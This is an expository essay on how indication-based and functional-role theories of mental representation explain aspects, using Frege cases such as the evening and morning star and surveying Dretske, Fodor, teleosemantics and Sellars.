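# Functional-Role and Indication-Based Accounts of Mental Representation, and the Representation of Objects Under Aspects

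## What it means to represent an object under an aspect

A mental representation is a state of mind that is about something: a belief about a planet, a desire for a drink, a memory of a street. Philosophers disagree about what gives such a state its subject matter. On indication accounts, a state represents the condition that it reliably occurs with and because of, much as the needle of a fuel gauge stands for the level in the tank. On functional-role accounts, a state represents what it does because of its place inside the system: what produces it, which other states it leads to, and what behaviour results. Both kinds of account have to cope with a familiar fact about thinking. A thought about an object presents that object in some particular way. A person can think of Venus as the evening star without thinking of it as the morning star, although they are one planet. The way in which a state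 presents what it is about is its aspect. (Other authors write "mode of presentation", "guise" or "aspectual shape".)

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, uses the example of a small patch of blue ink on a map that means there is water at a certain spot. The ink is the vehicle, the physical item that represents, and it has a size, a colour and a chemical make-up. The content is that there is water at that spot. Vehicle and content can vary separately. A printer could mark the same water with grey hatching, and on an election map the same blue could mark a district that voted one way. In a brain the vehicle is presumably a pattern of neural firing, and in an artificial neural network it may be an activation vector, the list of numbers that a layer of the network computes.

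If a lake dries up, the blue patch on a map still means water, and the map is now wrong. Dretske holds that beliefs, if they are internal representations, must also be able to misrepresent how things stand. Content determines whether a state is correct. Someone who believes that the earth moves has a belief about the earth, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, that belief is true if and only if the earth moves. A desire, by contrast, succeeds when the world comes to match it.

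### The evening star and the morning star

Venus shines in the west after sunset for some months and in the east before dawn for others. Suppose Nadia has watched it at both times and learned to call it the "evening star" at dusk and the "morning star" at dawn, but doesn't know that they are the same object. She has read that the evening star is a planet, but she thinks the morning star is an ordinary star and says no if asked whether it is a planet.

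The philosopher Saul Kripke formulated a principle for getting from speech to belief, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* calls "disquotation". According to this principle, someone who accepts a sentence sincerely, on reflection and with a proper command of the language believes what the sentence expresses. Nadia accepts both "The evening star is a planet" and "The morning star is not a planet" in this way, so she believes that the evening star is a planet and that the morning star is not.

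Suppose that a belief of this simple kind involves only an object and a property that the believer ascribes to it. In both of Nadia's beliefs, the object is Venus and the property is being a planet. It follows that she believes both that Venus is a planet and that it is not. This is a flat contradiction, and people who believe such contradictions are irrational.

But Nadia isn't irrational. She couldn't find the mistake just by thinking, because nothing she already knows would reveal it. She would need to ask an astronomer or watch the sky carefully for several months. So part of the supposition must be false, and the natural candidate is the idea that only a belief's object and property matter. Her two beliefs also differ in how they present Venus.

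Philosophers call this a Frege case, after the German logician Gottlob Frege, who raised the puzzle in 1892. Recanati, in *Meaning and reference*, describes the general pattern: a rational person accepts one statement and rejects another, though the two differ only in which term they use for the same thing. In his example, a man sees someone in a mirror whose trousers are on fire, and doesn't realise that he is looking at himself. He believes "His trousers are burning" but not "My trousers are burning". He may have an excellent view of the man in the mirror, so a lack of detail about how that man looks doesn't explain his mistake.

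The puzzle about Venus also arises with proper names. "The evening star" looks like a description, something like "the bright body in the west at dusk", and "the morning star" looks like another, so one might object that the phrases bring in different properties and are not just two labels for one object. Philosophers usually avoid this objection by using proper names. Taylor (1998), in *Propositional attitude statements*, states the problem with "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus", old names for Venus at dusk and at dawn. Others use Lois Lane, the reporter in the Superman stories, who believes that Superman is strong and that her colleague Clark Kent is not. Because the puzzle remains in these cases, we can keep using "evening star" and "morning star" as co-referring names (names that stand for the same object).

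### Sense and reference

Frege came to the problem through statements of identity. "The evening star is the evening star" is trivial, but "The evening star is the morning star" was once a discovery. The lecture notes *Frege on sense and reference* reconstruct his argument as follows. A person can understand both sentences and know only that the first is true. To understand a sentence is to know its meaning, so a person who understands two sentences with the same meaning will know that they have the same meaning, and hence that if one is true, the other is too. The two identity sentences therefore differ in meaning. Since their names stand for the same object, the meaning of a name is not simply the object it stands for.

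The argument depends mostly on the premise about understanding. One can reject that premise, and with it the argument, by holding that a competent speaker could understand two words with the same meaning without noticing that they have the same meaning.

Frege concluded that a name has both a reference, which is the object, and a sense, which contains the way the object is presented. He compared this to looking at the Moon through a telescope. The Moon is like the reference, the image inside the telescope is like the sense, and the image on the observer's retina is like a private idea. The image in the telescope shows only one side of the Moon and depends on where the telescope stands, but several people can look at it. Senses are also partial but public. Two strangers can both think of Venus as the evening star, even if they picture it differently.

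As Recanati explains the theory, a sense corresponds to properties that the thinker knows the object has and uses to pick it out. The reference is whatever actually has those properties. One person might think of Napoleon as the winner at Austerlitz, and another might think of him as the loser at Waterloo. A name such as "Napoleon" calls up more than one such description, and Recanati compares the collection to a file with many entries.

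Fregeans therefore include the aspect in the content of Nadia's belief, while Russellians treat it as part of how she believes that content.

### Swapping names in a belief report

Classical logic has a rule for identities. Given that *a* is *b*, and given a true sentence that contains the name *a*, one may put *b* in place of *a*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* illustrates it with a city: Istanbul is Constantinople, Istanbul straddles Europe and Asia, so Constantinople straddles Europe and Asia. Nothing could be safer. The rule applied to Nadia gives this:

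1. The evening star is the morning star.
2. Nadia believes that the evening star is a planet.
3. So Nadia believes that the morning star is a planet.

The premises are true and the conclusion seems false. Nadia doesn't know that line 1 is true, which explains why she wouldn't draw the conclusion herself. It doesn't explain why the inference seems to fail, because no premise is about what she knows. The inference is for the people who describe her to draw, and they know that there is only one planet.

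The case for calling line 3 false rests on a companion principle to disquotation, which says that someone who sincerely and competently denies a sentence, or withholds assent from it, does not believe what it expresses. Nadia denies "The morning star is a planet", so by this principle she doesn't believe it. A reporter who makes the substitution anyway asserts both that she believes it and that she doesn't, so the reporter now risks contradiction, as Nadia did earlier.

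Frege responded that names change their reference after "believes that". "The evening star" stands for Venus in an ordinary sentence, but for its usual sense in a belief report. The two names then stand for different things in lines 2 and 3, so the inference is not an instance of the rule about identities, and the rule still holds.

Many philosophers dislike the idea that words in belief reports shift from referring to their usual objects to referring to senses. Suppose someone says that Jill climbed a hill with Jack, and that Jack believes she set off before him. "She" seems to refer to Jill herself, not to a sense. But a Fregean can give up the shift and still keep senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with W. V. Quine's example of the painter Giorgione, who was also known as Barbarelli. "Giorgione was so-called because of his size" is true, but replacing "Giorgione"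 with "Barbarelli" makes it false. Both names still refer to the man, but "so-called" also refers back to the name used. "Believes" may be sensitive to senses in a similar way.

Belief reports are only a rough guide to aspects. Someone can point at Clark Kent and truly say "Lois believes that he is strong" without conveying anything about how Lois thinks of him. Substitution failure is a feature of sentences, while aspects belong to the mental states those sentences describe, and a state has its aspect whether or not anyone reports it.

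### Water and H2O

Venus is an individual. Properties and kinds of stuff raise the problem too, as Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, brings out with a thirsty man who wants a glass of water and does not want a glass of H2O. The same liquid would satisfy either desire. Yet the man can think of it as water with no thought of its chemistry, and Searle insists that this difference must matter to the man himself, from his own point of view. He calls the feature "aspectual shape" and holds that every belief and desire has one, which is part of what makes it the state that it is. (Searle (1990), in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, goes on to argue from aspects to a necessary link between mental representation and consciousness.)

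The water case is harder than the Venus case in one respect. Venus has two properties, shining at dusk and shining at dawn, and a theorist can hope to explain two aspects of the planet by linking each to a different property. This approach is not available for water, because everything that is water is H2O and vice versa, so no sample has one property without the other.

Two properties are coextensive when exactly the same things have them. The strength of the connection between the properties matters, and three grades are worth distinguishing.

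Some properties are coextensive by accident. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an imaginary garage that holds three Bentley racing cars from the 1920s, the only three Bentley ever built, and no other cars. Being a car in that garage and being a Bentley racing car then belong to exactly the same things. But if the owner had also parked a Bugatti there, it would have had the first property without the second.

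Laws of nature can connect two properties more tightly than coincidence does. Dretske points out that whatever is water has oxygen atoms in it, and contrasts this lawful connection with a world in which all spheres merely happen to be plastic. The connection between water and oxygen holds in only one direction, since rust and air also contain oxygen. Mass provides an example of a connection in both directions. A body's inertial mass is its resistance to being accelerated, and its gravitational mass measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. As far as anyone has been able to measure, these are always equal, so the bodies with an inertial mass of one kilogram are exactly those with a gravitational mass of one kilogram. The usual view is that the two masses could differ only if the laws of physics were different.

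Two properties are necessarily coextensive when nothing could have one without the other, whatever the laws of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* gives the example of being an equilateral triangle and being an equiangular triangle. No triangle could have three equal sides and unequal angles. Following Kripke, many philosophers also count being water and being H2O as necessarily coextensive, on the ground that being H2O is what it is to be water.

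Beliefs can differ at all three grades. A carpenter who has measured the sides of a triangular frame may believe that it is equilateral and have no opinion about its angles. A concept is "hyperintensional" if it separates contents that are true in exactly the same possible situations, and belief seems to be such a concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) notes that everyone knows that all woodchucks are woodchucks, but one might have to learn from a zoologist that all woodchucks are whistle-pigs.

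Philosophers also dispute whether properties that necessarily go together are two properties or one. *Hyperintensionality*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes the view that they are one. If so, water and H2O are like Venus after all, with one thing to represent and two ways of representing it. If they are two, the thirsty man's desire somehow represents one property and not the other, even though the two necessarily go together.

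### Three demands on a theory

Anyone who proposes to explain aspects, whether by indication or functional role or in some other way, has three things to account for.

The first is difference. Nadia has two representations of one planet, and something about her, or about how she is connected to the planet, must make them two. Fregeans and Russellians both must explain this, since they disagree only about where the difference belongs.

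A theorist also has to explain why each representation presents the aspect it does. Finding some difference between two representations is not enough, because two copies of a map printed in slightly different blues have different vehicles but present the lake in the same way. The theorist has to explain why one of Nadia's states presents Venus as the evening star and the other as the morning star, rather than the reverse, and why the thirsty man's desire presents what he wants as water.

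Finally, an account must explain how each representation can be wrong. Dretske describes a child who has learned what birds are, sees an airplane and says "bird", mistakenly representing the airplane as a bird. Such a mistake involves one representation at a time, even when two represent the same object. If Nadia sees Jupiter in the west one evening and thinks "there's the evening star", she has misapplied her evening-star representation but not her morning-star representation, which she wasn't using.

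## Accounts based on indication

A tree usually adds one ring a year, so twelve rings in a stump mean that the tree died at the age of twelve. Smoke over an untouched forest means that there is a fire. The spots on Colleen's face mean that she has measles. Philosophers call this relation natural meaning. It holds whether or not anyone interprets the signs, and it held before there were any people. Indication accounts try to explain the content of thoughts in terms of natural meaning.

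The English sentence "Colleen has measles" means that she has measles only because English speakers use it to express that thought. Thoughts can't all get their content in this way. If a thought has its content only because a second thought interprets it, then the second needs a third, and so on without end, as Papineau points out in *Teleosemantics* (2016). So some states must have content without an interpreter. Natural signs are a promising starting point for explaining how, because they seem to have meaning without being interpreted.

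The explanation must also not be circular. Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin style*, asks for a condition under which one thing represents another, stated without words like "means", "about" or "true". He knows of only two serious candidates, resemblance and causation, and thinks resemblance certainly fails. Resemblance is symmetrical, but a portrait represents its sitter without the sitter representing the portrait. And a thought about this particular tiger is not about other tigers, however much they look like it. Causation does better on both counts. For example, any number of tigers could have made a set of tracks, but only one did.

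Dennis Stampe, whose 1977 paper began the current interest in causal theories, made the same point with identical twins. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* retells it, a photograph of Judy looks exactly as much like her twin Trudy, but it is a photograph of Judy because she was in front of the camera. Stampe also saw that a thought isn't about everything that causes it. A blow to the head might make someone think of a dog, but the thought isn't about the blow. Most work on causal theories since then has tried to specify which causes determine what a thought is about.

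### Dretske's definition of information

Dretske gave the idea a precise form. He borrowed from the mathematical theory of communication, in which engineers measure how much the state of a receiver depends on the state of a source. His definition concerns a single signal *r* and what it shows about some object *s*:

> *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* if and only if Pr(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1, while Pr(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1.

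The letter *k* stands for whatever the receiver already knows. The first clause requires that *s* is certain to be *F*, given the signal and this background knowledge. The second requires that this was not certain beforehand. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is gas in the tank if the probability of this, given the gauge's reading, is 1.

Background knowledge affects what information a message carries because it can rule out alternatives. Suppose a chess player hears that her opponent's knight has not moved to a certain square. If she already knows that only one other square was open to it, the message carries the information that the knight is on that square. Someone who doesn't know the position learns much less from the same message.

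The probabilities must also reflect laws of nature rather than luck. If a thermometer reads 72 degrees and the room next door happens to be at 72 degrees too, the thermometer still carries information only about its own room. It would have read differently if its own room had been colder, but not if the room next door had been.

Dretske has three reasons for insisting on a probability of exactly 1. First, with a threshold of 0.9, a signal could carry the information that an animal is a dog (probability 0.91) and the information that it is brown (also 0.91) without carrying the information that it is a brown dog, since the probability of both together might be only 0.82. Second, information would be lost in transmission. If each copy of a message is faithful with probability 0.91, a copy of a copy is faithful with a probability of about 0.83, which is below the threshold even though each step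 was above it. Third, Dretske wants information to be able to give a person knowledge, and someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones doesn't know that it is red.

Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thinks the requirement is a mistake, but that Dretske's general plan could work without it. The obvious worry is that hardly anything outside mathematics is certain. The spring in a gauge, for example, could always break. Dretske replies that when people judge what an instrument's reading shows, they hold some things fixed, such as the spring and the wiring. He calls these the channel conditions. Similarly, people call a refrigerator empty even though it contains air.

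A signal usually carries many pieces of information. If a state guarantees that there is a tuba in the room, it also guarantees that there is a brass instrument, yet a person can recognise a tuba without knowing what a brass instrument is. Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation II*, calls this the specificity problem. Dretske's solution is to identify the content of a mental representation with the most specific information it carries about the object.

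### Why an indicator cannot be wrong

Nothing can carry the information that *s* is *F* unless *s* is *F*. If a drought stopped a tree from growing a ring one year, the twelve rings on its stump don't mean that the tree was twelve years old. A forester who counts them will get the age wrong, but the rings don't naturally mean something false. Dretske accepts this and compares false information to a decoy duck, which isn't a kind of duck.

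A belief, by contrast, keeps its content even when it is false, as the map of the dried-up lake does, and an account of content has to explain how.

Fodor uses this to argue against simple causal theories. Suppose a belief's truth condition is whatever causes the belief. The cause must have occurred to have had any effect, so the truth condition has been met and the belief is true. On such a theory, a state gets a truth condition only when that condition holds.

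### The disjunction problem

An invented example illustrates the difficulty. A ewe spends her life in one field, where 100 dogs, 50 foxes and 850 rabbits pass her. Only the dogs are dangerous to her. A brain state, D, occurs when 90 of the dogs and 10 of the foxes pass, but never when a rabbit does. One would like to say that D means "dog", that it was right 90 times and wrong 10 times, and that it missed 10 dogs.

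The following table compares some candidates for what D means. (Suppose that 60 of the dogs came by in daylight and that D occurred for all of them. The last row concerns the image in the ewe's eye, and the next subsection discusses it.)

| Candidate | Probability of the candidate, given D | Probability of D, given the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| a dog | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| a fox | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| a dog or a fox | 1.00 | 0.67 |
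| a dog in daylight | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| a certain pattern on the retina | 1.00 | 1.00 |

By Dretske's definition, D carries the information that there is a dog or a fox, but not that there is a dog, because the probability of a dog given D is only 0.90. If D means whatever it carries information about, then it means "dog or fox", and the ewe was right all 100 times. The disjunction problem is that any mistake a creature makes can be redescribed in this way, as a correct response to a longer list of things.

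Lowering the threshold to 0.9 doesn't help. "Dog" would now qualify, but so would "dog or fox", with a higher probability. Roche and Sober show in *Disjunction and Distality* that whenever a state sometimes occurs with dogs and sometimes with foxes, "dog or fox" is more probable given the state than "dog" is.

The third column looks more promising. It gives the probability of D given each condition, rather than the reverse, and this is higher for "dog" (0.90) than for "dog or fox" (0.67). Robert Rupert has proposed a theory along these lines, in which a mental term refers to the kind of thing that is most efficient at causing it. But the probability is higher still for "dog in daylight", which is not what D means. Rupert avoids this result by restricting his theory to natural kinds, such as biological species and chemical substances, which exclude both "dog in daylight" and "dog or fox".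 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises another difficulty. A town child may think of pigs whenever someone asks "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" but often fail to recognise a real pig. If questions count as a natural kind, Rupert's theory implies that the child's thought is about the question.

### The distality problem

A dog affects the ewe's brain only through light, her eyes and her optic nerves. Philosophers call the problem of explaining why D means the dog, and not the pattern that the dog produces on her retina, the distality problem. The dog is the distal (more distant) cause and the retinal pattern is the proximal (nearer) one. Ryder compares the case to a fuel gauge, whose needle depends on both the gasoline in the tank and the current in the wire behind the dashboard.

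In the table, the retinal pattern occurs on exactly the 100 occasions when D does, so it gets a perfect score in both columns. Real eyes are messier, but the advantage of the nearer cause is quite general. Since the dog acts on D only through the pattern, the probabilities obey an equation that Roche and Sober use in their proof:

> Pr(D | dog) − Pr(D) = [Pr(D | pattern) − Pr(D)] × [Pr(pattern | dog) − Pr(pattern)] / [1 − Pr(pattern)]

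The left side is how much a dog raises the probability of D, in the example 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. The right side is how much the pattern raises the probability of D, 0.90, multiplied by a factor of 0.80 / 0.90. That factor is less than 1 unless dogs produce the pattern every time, so the dog raises the probability of D by less than the pattern does. In general, a step in a causal chain can weaken the connection with what came before it but can't strengthen it.

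Roche and Sober examined seven basic rules for reading a state's content off such probabilities, together with 240 combinations of them. Some of the rules can solve the disjunction problem and others can solve the distality problem, but none can solve both. They did find one odd formula that passes both of their tests, which subtracts the square of a candidate's prior probability from the square of its probability given the state. They don't recommend it, and it fails if dogs and foxes both make the state more likely, as they do here, where it gives 0.80 for "dog" and 0.98 for "dog or fox". They tested a limited set of rules and think people should keep looking for better ones.

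Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, doubts that the strongest correlation determines content. Every brain state correlates with many conditions. An animal's alarm state may correlate better with a shadow on the retina than with predators, yet still represent predators. It may even represent a predator when one is unlikely to be present. So most defenders of indication have supplemented the probabilities with a way to identify either the occasions that fix content or the cause that does.

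### Normal conditions

Stampe's addition is the simplest. Tree rings match years only if the weather is normal, so perhaps D means whatever causes it when conditions are normal. Suppose all ten of the ewe's mistakes about foxes happened at dusk. In daylight D occurred 60 times, always with a dog present, so the probability of a dog, given D and daylight, is 1. D therefore means "dog", and at dusk the ewe sometimes misapplies it.

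Which conditions count as normal depends on what is being recognised. Good light is normal for recognising a tuba, as Ryder notes, but recognising a star requires darkness. It seems that one has to know what a state means before one can say which conditions are normal for it, so normal conditions can't explain what it means.

People with healthy eyes can still misperceive colour in good light. In *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Wallis (2012) describes a figure in which closely spaced light and dark patterns make one patch of purple look much darker than another patch of the same colour. The error arises because the visual system pools signals from neighbouring cells, which usually makes vision more accurate. The only apparent reason to classify such figures as abnormal is that people misperceive them.

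Defenders of normal conditions sometimes compare them to the idealisations of physics. The ideal gas law leaves out the size of molecules but still predicts the behaviour of most gases well. Wallis thinks the comparison works against them. Physicists stop applying the law when the pressure is too high for its assumptions to hold, but defenders of normal conditions have to use the meaning D has in daylight to explain what goes wrong at dusk, when conditions are no longer normal. Fodor similarly asks why D, if it means "dog" in good conditions, shouldn't mean "dog or fox" in bad ones. Appealing to normal conditions also doesn't solve the distality problem, because the retinal pattern is there in daylight too.

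### Learning and acquired functions

Dretske's own solution was to let a concept's content depend on how a person learned it. A teacher shows a child dogs and many other animals in good light and at close range, and corrects the child's mistakes. By the end, the child's head contains a type of structure that responds to the information that something is a dog. Its function is now to carry that information, roughly as the function of blue ink on a map is to mark water. If a fox at dusk later triggers the structure, the child has a false belief, because this instance of the structure has failed to perform the function of its type.

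Fodor objects that there is no clear moment at which learning ends. Children use a word both correctly and incorrectly for months before their use settles, and adults go on adjusting their concepts. His deeper objection is that the lessons don't determine which concept the child learned. If the child had seen a fox at dusk on the last day, the fox would also have triggered the structure. So one could equally say that the child learned to respond to dogs or foxes, and that applying the concept to a fox after the lessons is correct. Appealing to the teacher's intention to teach "dog" would use one person's thoughts to explain the content of another's, which brings back the regress.

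In his later work, Dretske replaced the teacher with conditioning. As the philosopher Stephen Stich describes this version, an animal has an inner state that indicates some condition, and experience links that state to a movement because of what it indicates. The state then has the function of indicating that condition. The ewe might acquire her response this way if running when D occurred had saved her from being bitten. This version doesn't require anyone to intend anything, and the foxes matter less because running from a fox never did her any good.

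Jesse Prinz makes a related proposal. He holds that a concept refers to things that reliably cause it in nearby possible worlds, as long as something of that sort also caused the person to form the concept. Artiga (2012), in *Prinz's Theory of Conceptual Content*, asks us to imagine a man who forms a concept on seeing a caiman and then applies it to crocodiles for the rest of his life. On Prinz's view, he has been wrong about every crocodile. Prinz could say that the man formed a new concept at some point, but Artiga finds it implausible that there was an exact moment when this happened. It is more natural to think that his concept gradually came to mean "crocodile", which suggests that what a concept refers to depends on a longer history of use.

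### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own theory, which he developed after criticising the others, doesn't appeal to history. Dogs cause D in the ewe, and so do foxes at dusk. On his account, the second connection depends on the first. Foxes cause D only because they look like dogs and dogs cause D. If dogs stopped causing D, foxes would stop too, but if the ewe learned to tell foxes from dogs, dogs would still cause D. Fodor calls this one-way dependence asymmetric.

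In the encyclopedia's formulation, D means "dog" if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that dogs cause D.
2. If anything else causes D, its doing so depends on the fact that dogs cause D, and not the other way round.
3. The dependence holds at a single time. It is not just that one connection came before the other.

The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so first, but salivation doesn't mean "food". After training, the bell could still make the dog salivate even if food no longer did.

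This is an elegant way to allow for error, since mistaken uses of a concept do seem to depend on correct ones. But D is a pattern of chemical events in some neurons, and the theory needs to explain why foxes can set it off only because dogs can. The natural answer, that D means "dog" and the ewe takes foxes for dogs, is circular because it relies on the meaning that Fodor wanted the dependence to explain. Shea says the source of the dependence was never explained.

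Some causes of D don't depend on dogs. A scientist with an electrode could produce D in a ewe that had never responded to a dog, and this violates the second condition. Fodor can reply that he offers only a sufficient condition for content and that his theory doesn't apply to such cases. But Ryder observes that the theory may then apply to nothing, because an electrode could perhaps produce any brain state.

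The retinal pattern is a problem here too. Suppose again that dogs cause D only through a single retinal pattern. If dogs changed their appearance, they would no longer cause D, but the pattern still would. If the pattern stopped causing D, dogs would stop causing it too. The connection between dogs and D therefore depends on the connection between the pattern and D, so D would mean the pattern. Fodor answers that thoughts rarely depend on a single stimulus in this way. Almost anything can lead someone to think that there is a tuba nearby: a glint of brass, a low note, or a remark in any language the person understands. He argues that such an open-ended list of stimuli can't figure in a law, whereas tubas can. Ryder finds this reasonable for beliefs but not for perceptual states with a fixed set of triggers, and the ewe's D may well be such a state.

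### Teleosemantics

A column of mercury responds to the temperature and, to a lesser degree, to the pressure of the air. It is a thermometer rather than a pressure gauge because someone made it to measure temperature. Biological organs also have functions. Hearts pump blood and make thumping noises, but their function is to pump, because hearts exist today as a result of the pumping that earlier hearts did. Teleosemantics explains content in terms of such functions. Natural selection supplies them, so the theory needs neither a designer nor a teacher.

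Its defenders disagree about which function determines what a state represents. Some, including Karen Neander and Dretske in his later work, say that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau look instead at how the representation is used. They distinguish the mechanism that produces a representation from the one that uses it, which Millikan calls the consumer.

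In Papineau's general version of the idea, a consumer responds to a representation R with behaviour B, and its biological purpose is to achieve some end E. The content of R is then the condition C under which B will lead to E. His example is the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. The monkeys run into the trees when they hear one call, look up when they hear a second, and look down when they hear a third. Looking up is useful when there is an eagle about, so the second call means "eagle". The same account applies inside one animal, with the visual system as the producer and the system that controls movement as the consumer.

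Teleosemantics allows for a great deal of error. Papineau imagines that most eagle calls are false alarms, set off by clouds and airplanes, but calling could still benefit the monkeys. If missing an eagle is a thousand times as harmful as a needless glance upward, calling is worthwhile whenever the chance of an eagle is above about one in a thousand. The calls would have the function of getting monkeys out of the way of eagles even if 99 out of 100 were mistaken, just as sperm have the function of fertilising eggs although nearly all of them die without doing so. Such a call is a poor indicator of eagles, and on any theory that equates its meaning with its most likely cause, it would mean "cloud". Millikan's theory is therefore not really an indication account, although it developed alongside them.

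Considering the consumer also helps with distality, because running from a dog is useful to a ewe if there is a dog, whatever is on her retina. Neander's and Dretske's versions have more difficulty, because a detector helps an animal by responding both to a certain pattern of light and to what produced it. Both therefore seem to belong in the explanation of why the detector evolved. Millikan argues that one can solve the problem only by giving up the idea that content comes from indication.

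Even so, it is often unclear what was selected for. A frog snaps at small dark things that move past it, and in its natural surroundings these are mostly flies. The state that triggers the snap could mean "fly", "small dark moving thing" or "food", since catching flies, responding to small dark moving things and eating all helped the frog's ancestors to survive. Properties that always occur together are a problem for every account in this family. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an exchange about rabbits that freeze when they see a dog. Critics say that the rabbits might only be representing things that look like dogs. Millikan and Neander reply that dogs eat rabbits, while things that merely look like dogs do not. But if the danger is what matters, "predator" seems a better description than "dog".

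Natural selection also works too slowly to have given anyone a concept of skyscrapers. Defenders reply either that individuals acquire some functions by trial and error, or that evolution produced a general capacity for learning whose function is to create more specific detectors.

Ryder thinks the case of Swampman is probably the most common reason for rejecting teleosemantics. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, arranges its molecules exactly like those of the philosopher Donald Davidson. The resulting creature walks out and talks philosophy, but it has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so none of its states has a function. On the usual versions of the theory, it therefore isn't thinking about anything. Many people find this incredible. Papineau and Millikan reply that they are describing what content actually is, as a chemist does for water in saying that it is H2O.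 We can imagine water made of something else, but this doesn't show that such water is possible. Their view is also supported by the fact that Swampman surely can't be thinking about Davidson's mother, whom he has never met. His other thoughts may lack objects too, though this is harder to believe about his thought that the swamp is wet.

Nearly all the repairs face a different worry, because they allow a state to be wrong sometimes only if it is right on the occasions that fix its content. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that some experiences might be wrong every time and in the same way. For example, it may turn out that nothing has the colours people see. If so, red was never there to cause an experience of red, and it is hard to see how the experience could have come to represent it. Whether colours exist is a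 question about the world, so it would be odd if a theory of content settled it in advance.

### What indication explains well

The case for indication is strongest in perception. The neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex and found that some respond to lines at a particular angle. When a cell that responds to horizontal lines fires quickly, a horizontal line is more likely to be in view. Neuroscientists routinely use such findings to describe what cells represent, and researchers who train probes on artificial neural networks look for similar correlations. A theory of content built on indication therefore fits an established scientific practice.

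Indication-based accounts are less convincing for concepts further from the senses. Neither the number seven nor unicorns cause anything. One can try to build the concept of a unicorn from the concepts of a horse and a horn, but philosophers have had little success analysing ordinary concepts this way. Many defenders say that indication is only one source of content and use another kind of account for numbers and logical words such as "not".

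Indication also connects thoughts directly to the world, which helps to explain how people can know things. For Dretske, someone who sees Jimmy come home and believes that it is Jimmy knows this if the information that it is Jimmy causes the belief. If Jimmy has an identical twin who might well have come through the door instead, what the person sees doesn't carry that information, so they may be right that it is Jimmy without knowing it.

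The advantage Fodor valued most is that content doesn't depend on what else the thinker believes. Aristotle thought the stars were fixed to transparent spheres that turned around the earth, and an astronomer today would accept hardly any of his beliefs about them. Yet they disagree about the same things, which is possible only if both are thinking about stars. Wallis reports Fodor's explanation that stars caused Aristotle's thoughts about stars, as they cause ours, whatever theory he held. Likewise, Nadia is thinking about Venus when she looks east before dawn, even though she believes she is looking at an ordinary star.

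## Accounts based on functional role

People who understand "and" use it in the same way. If they accept that it is raining and also accept that it is cold, they are ready to accept that it is raining and cold, and if they accept the combined claim, they are ready to accept either half. Nothing in the world makes people think "and" in the way that dogs put the ewe into state D. It is hard to see what understanding the word could require beyond using it this way. Functional-role accounts extend this idea to mental representations in general.

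The account extends less obviously to a concept like red, which people apply in response to things they see. A light sensor can respond to red things as reliably as a person does without understanding anything. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, a detector lacks the right connections, because someone who has the concept also knows that whatever is red is coloured and not blue. Two terms can also have different roles while indicating the same thing. A cook who knows no chemistry may accept that table salt dissolves and have no opinion about whether sodium chloride does. The two terms play different roles in her thinking, but it is a further question whether they therefore present the salt in two ways.

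### Sellars and the game of language

Wilfrid Sellars worked out the first systematic account of this kind. In *Some Reflections on Language Games*, Sellars (1954) compares a language to a game with pieces, positions and moves. Unlike chess, language connects with the world through perception and action. When light from an orange pencil reaches Jacques's eye and he says that the pencil is orange, he makes a "language entry transition" from a stimulus to a position in the game. He may then infer that the pencil's colour is between red and yellow, which is a move within the language. If he tells himself that he must raise his hand, and then raises it, he makes a "language departure transition".

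This picture seems to lead to a regress. If learning a language means learning to obey its rules, and the rules are sentences, then a learner must already have a language in which to understand them. Sellars replies by comparing language learning to the honeybee's dance. Each wiggle occurs because of its place in the dance, since natural selection favoured bees wired to produce the whole pattern, but no bee has the pattern in mind. Similarly, adults can train a child to say the right things at the right times before the child knows any rules.

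In *Meaning as Functional Classification* (1974), Sellars holds that when people say what a word means, they classify it by its function. On his view, "'Und' means and" classifies the German word as one that does the job "and" does in English, although the sentence appears to report a relation between the word and some object. Someone might similarly explain an unfamiliar game by saying that a particular piece is the queen.

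Gauker (2025) objects that Sellars never makes clear what the moves and transitions are. One open question is whether an inference belongs to a word's role because speakers tend to make it or because they ought to. Philosophers since Sellars have disagreed about this, and the choice matters for explaining error. Saul Kripke imagined someone who says that 57 + 65 is 5. He may mean addition and have made a mistake, or he may mean a different function, which matches addition everywhere else but gives 5 for these two numbers, so that his answer is correct. If the role of "+" for him is only what he tends to say, it could be the same in both cases.

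What he ought to say distinguishes the two cases, but one must then explain why he ought to say 122 without relying on what he means by "+". Those who explain meaning by tendencies can include his tendency to correct himself, or ignore slips as physicists ignore friction. This resembles the appeal to normal conditions in indication accounts and has a similar weakness, because one has to know which answers are slips.

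### Harman and Field

Sellars was mainly concerned with speech, but Gilbert Harman applied the idea to thought in an essay that appears in the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*. He distinguishes using symbols to communicate from using them to calculate. Someone adding a column of figures, for example, isn't telling anyone anything, even herself. Harman treats concepts as symbols that people use to calculate.

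He also holds that concepts, rather than whole beliefs, have regular roles. The belief that one has bathed in Coca-Cola has a definite content, but hardly anyone has ever held it, so it has no established use. Its content comes from the concepts in it, which people use all the time.

Hartry Field gave the idea a mathematical form in 1977. As Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, describes it, Field compares how much confidence a thinker would have in two sentences given each possible piece of evidence:

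> *A* and *B* have the same role for a thinker if and only if Pr(*A* | *C*) = Pr(*B* | *C*) for every other sentence *C*.

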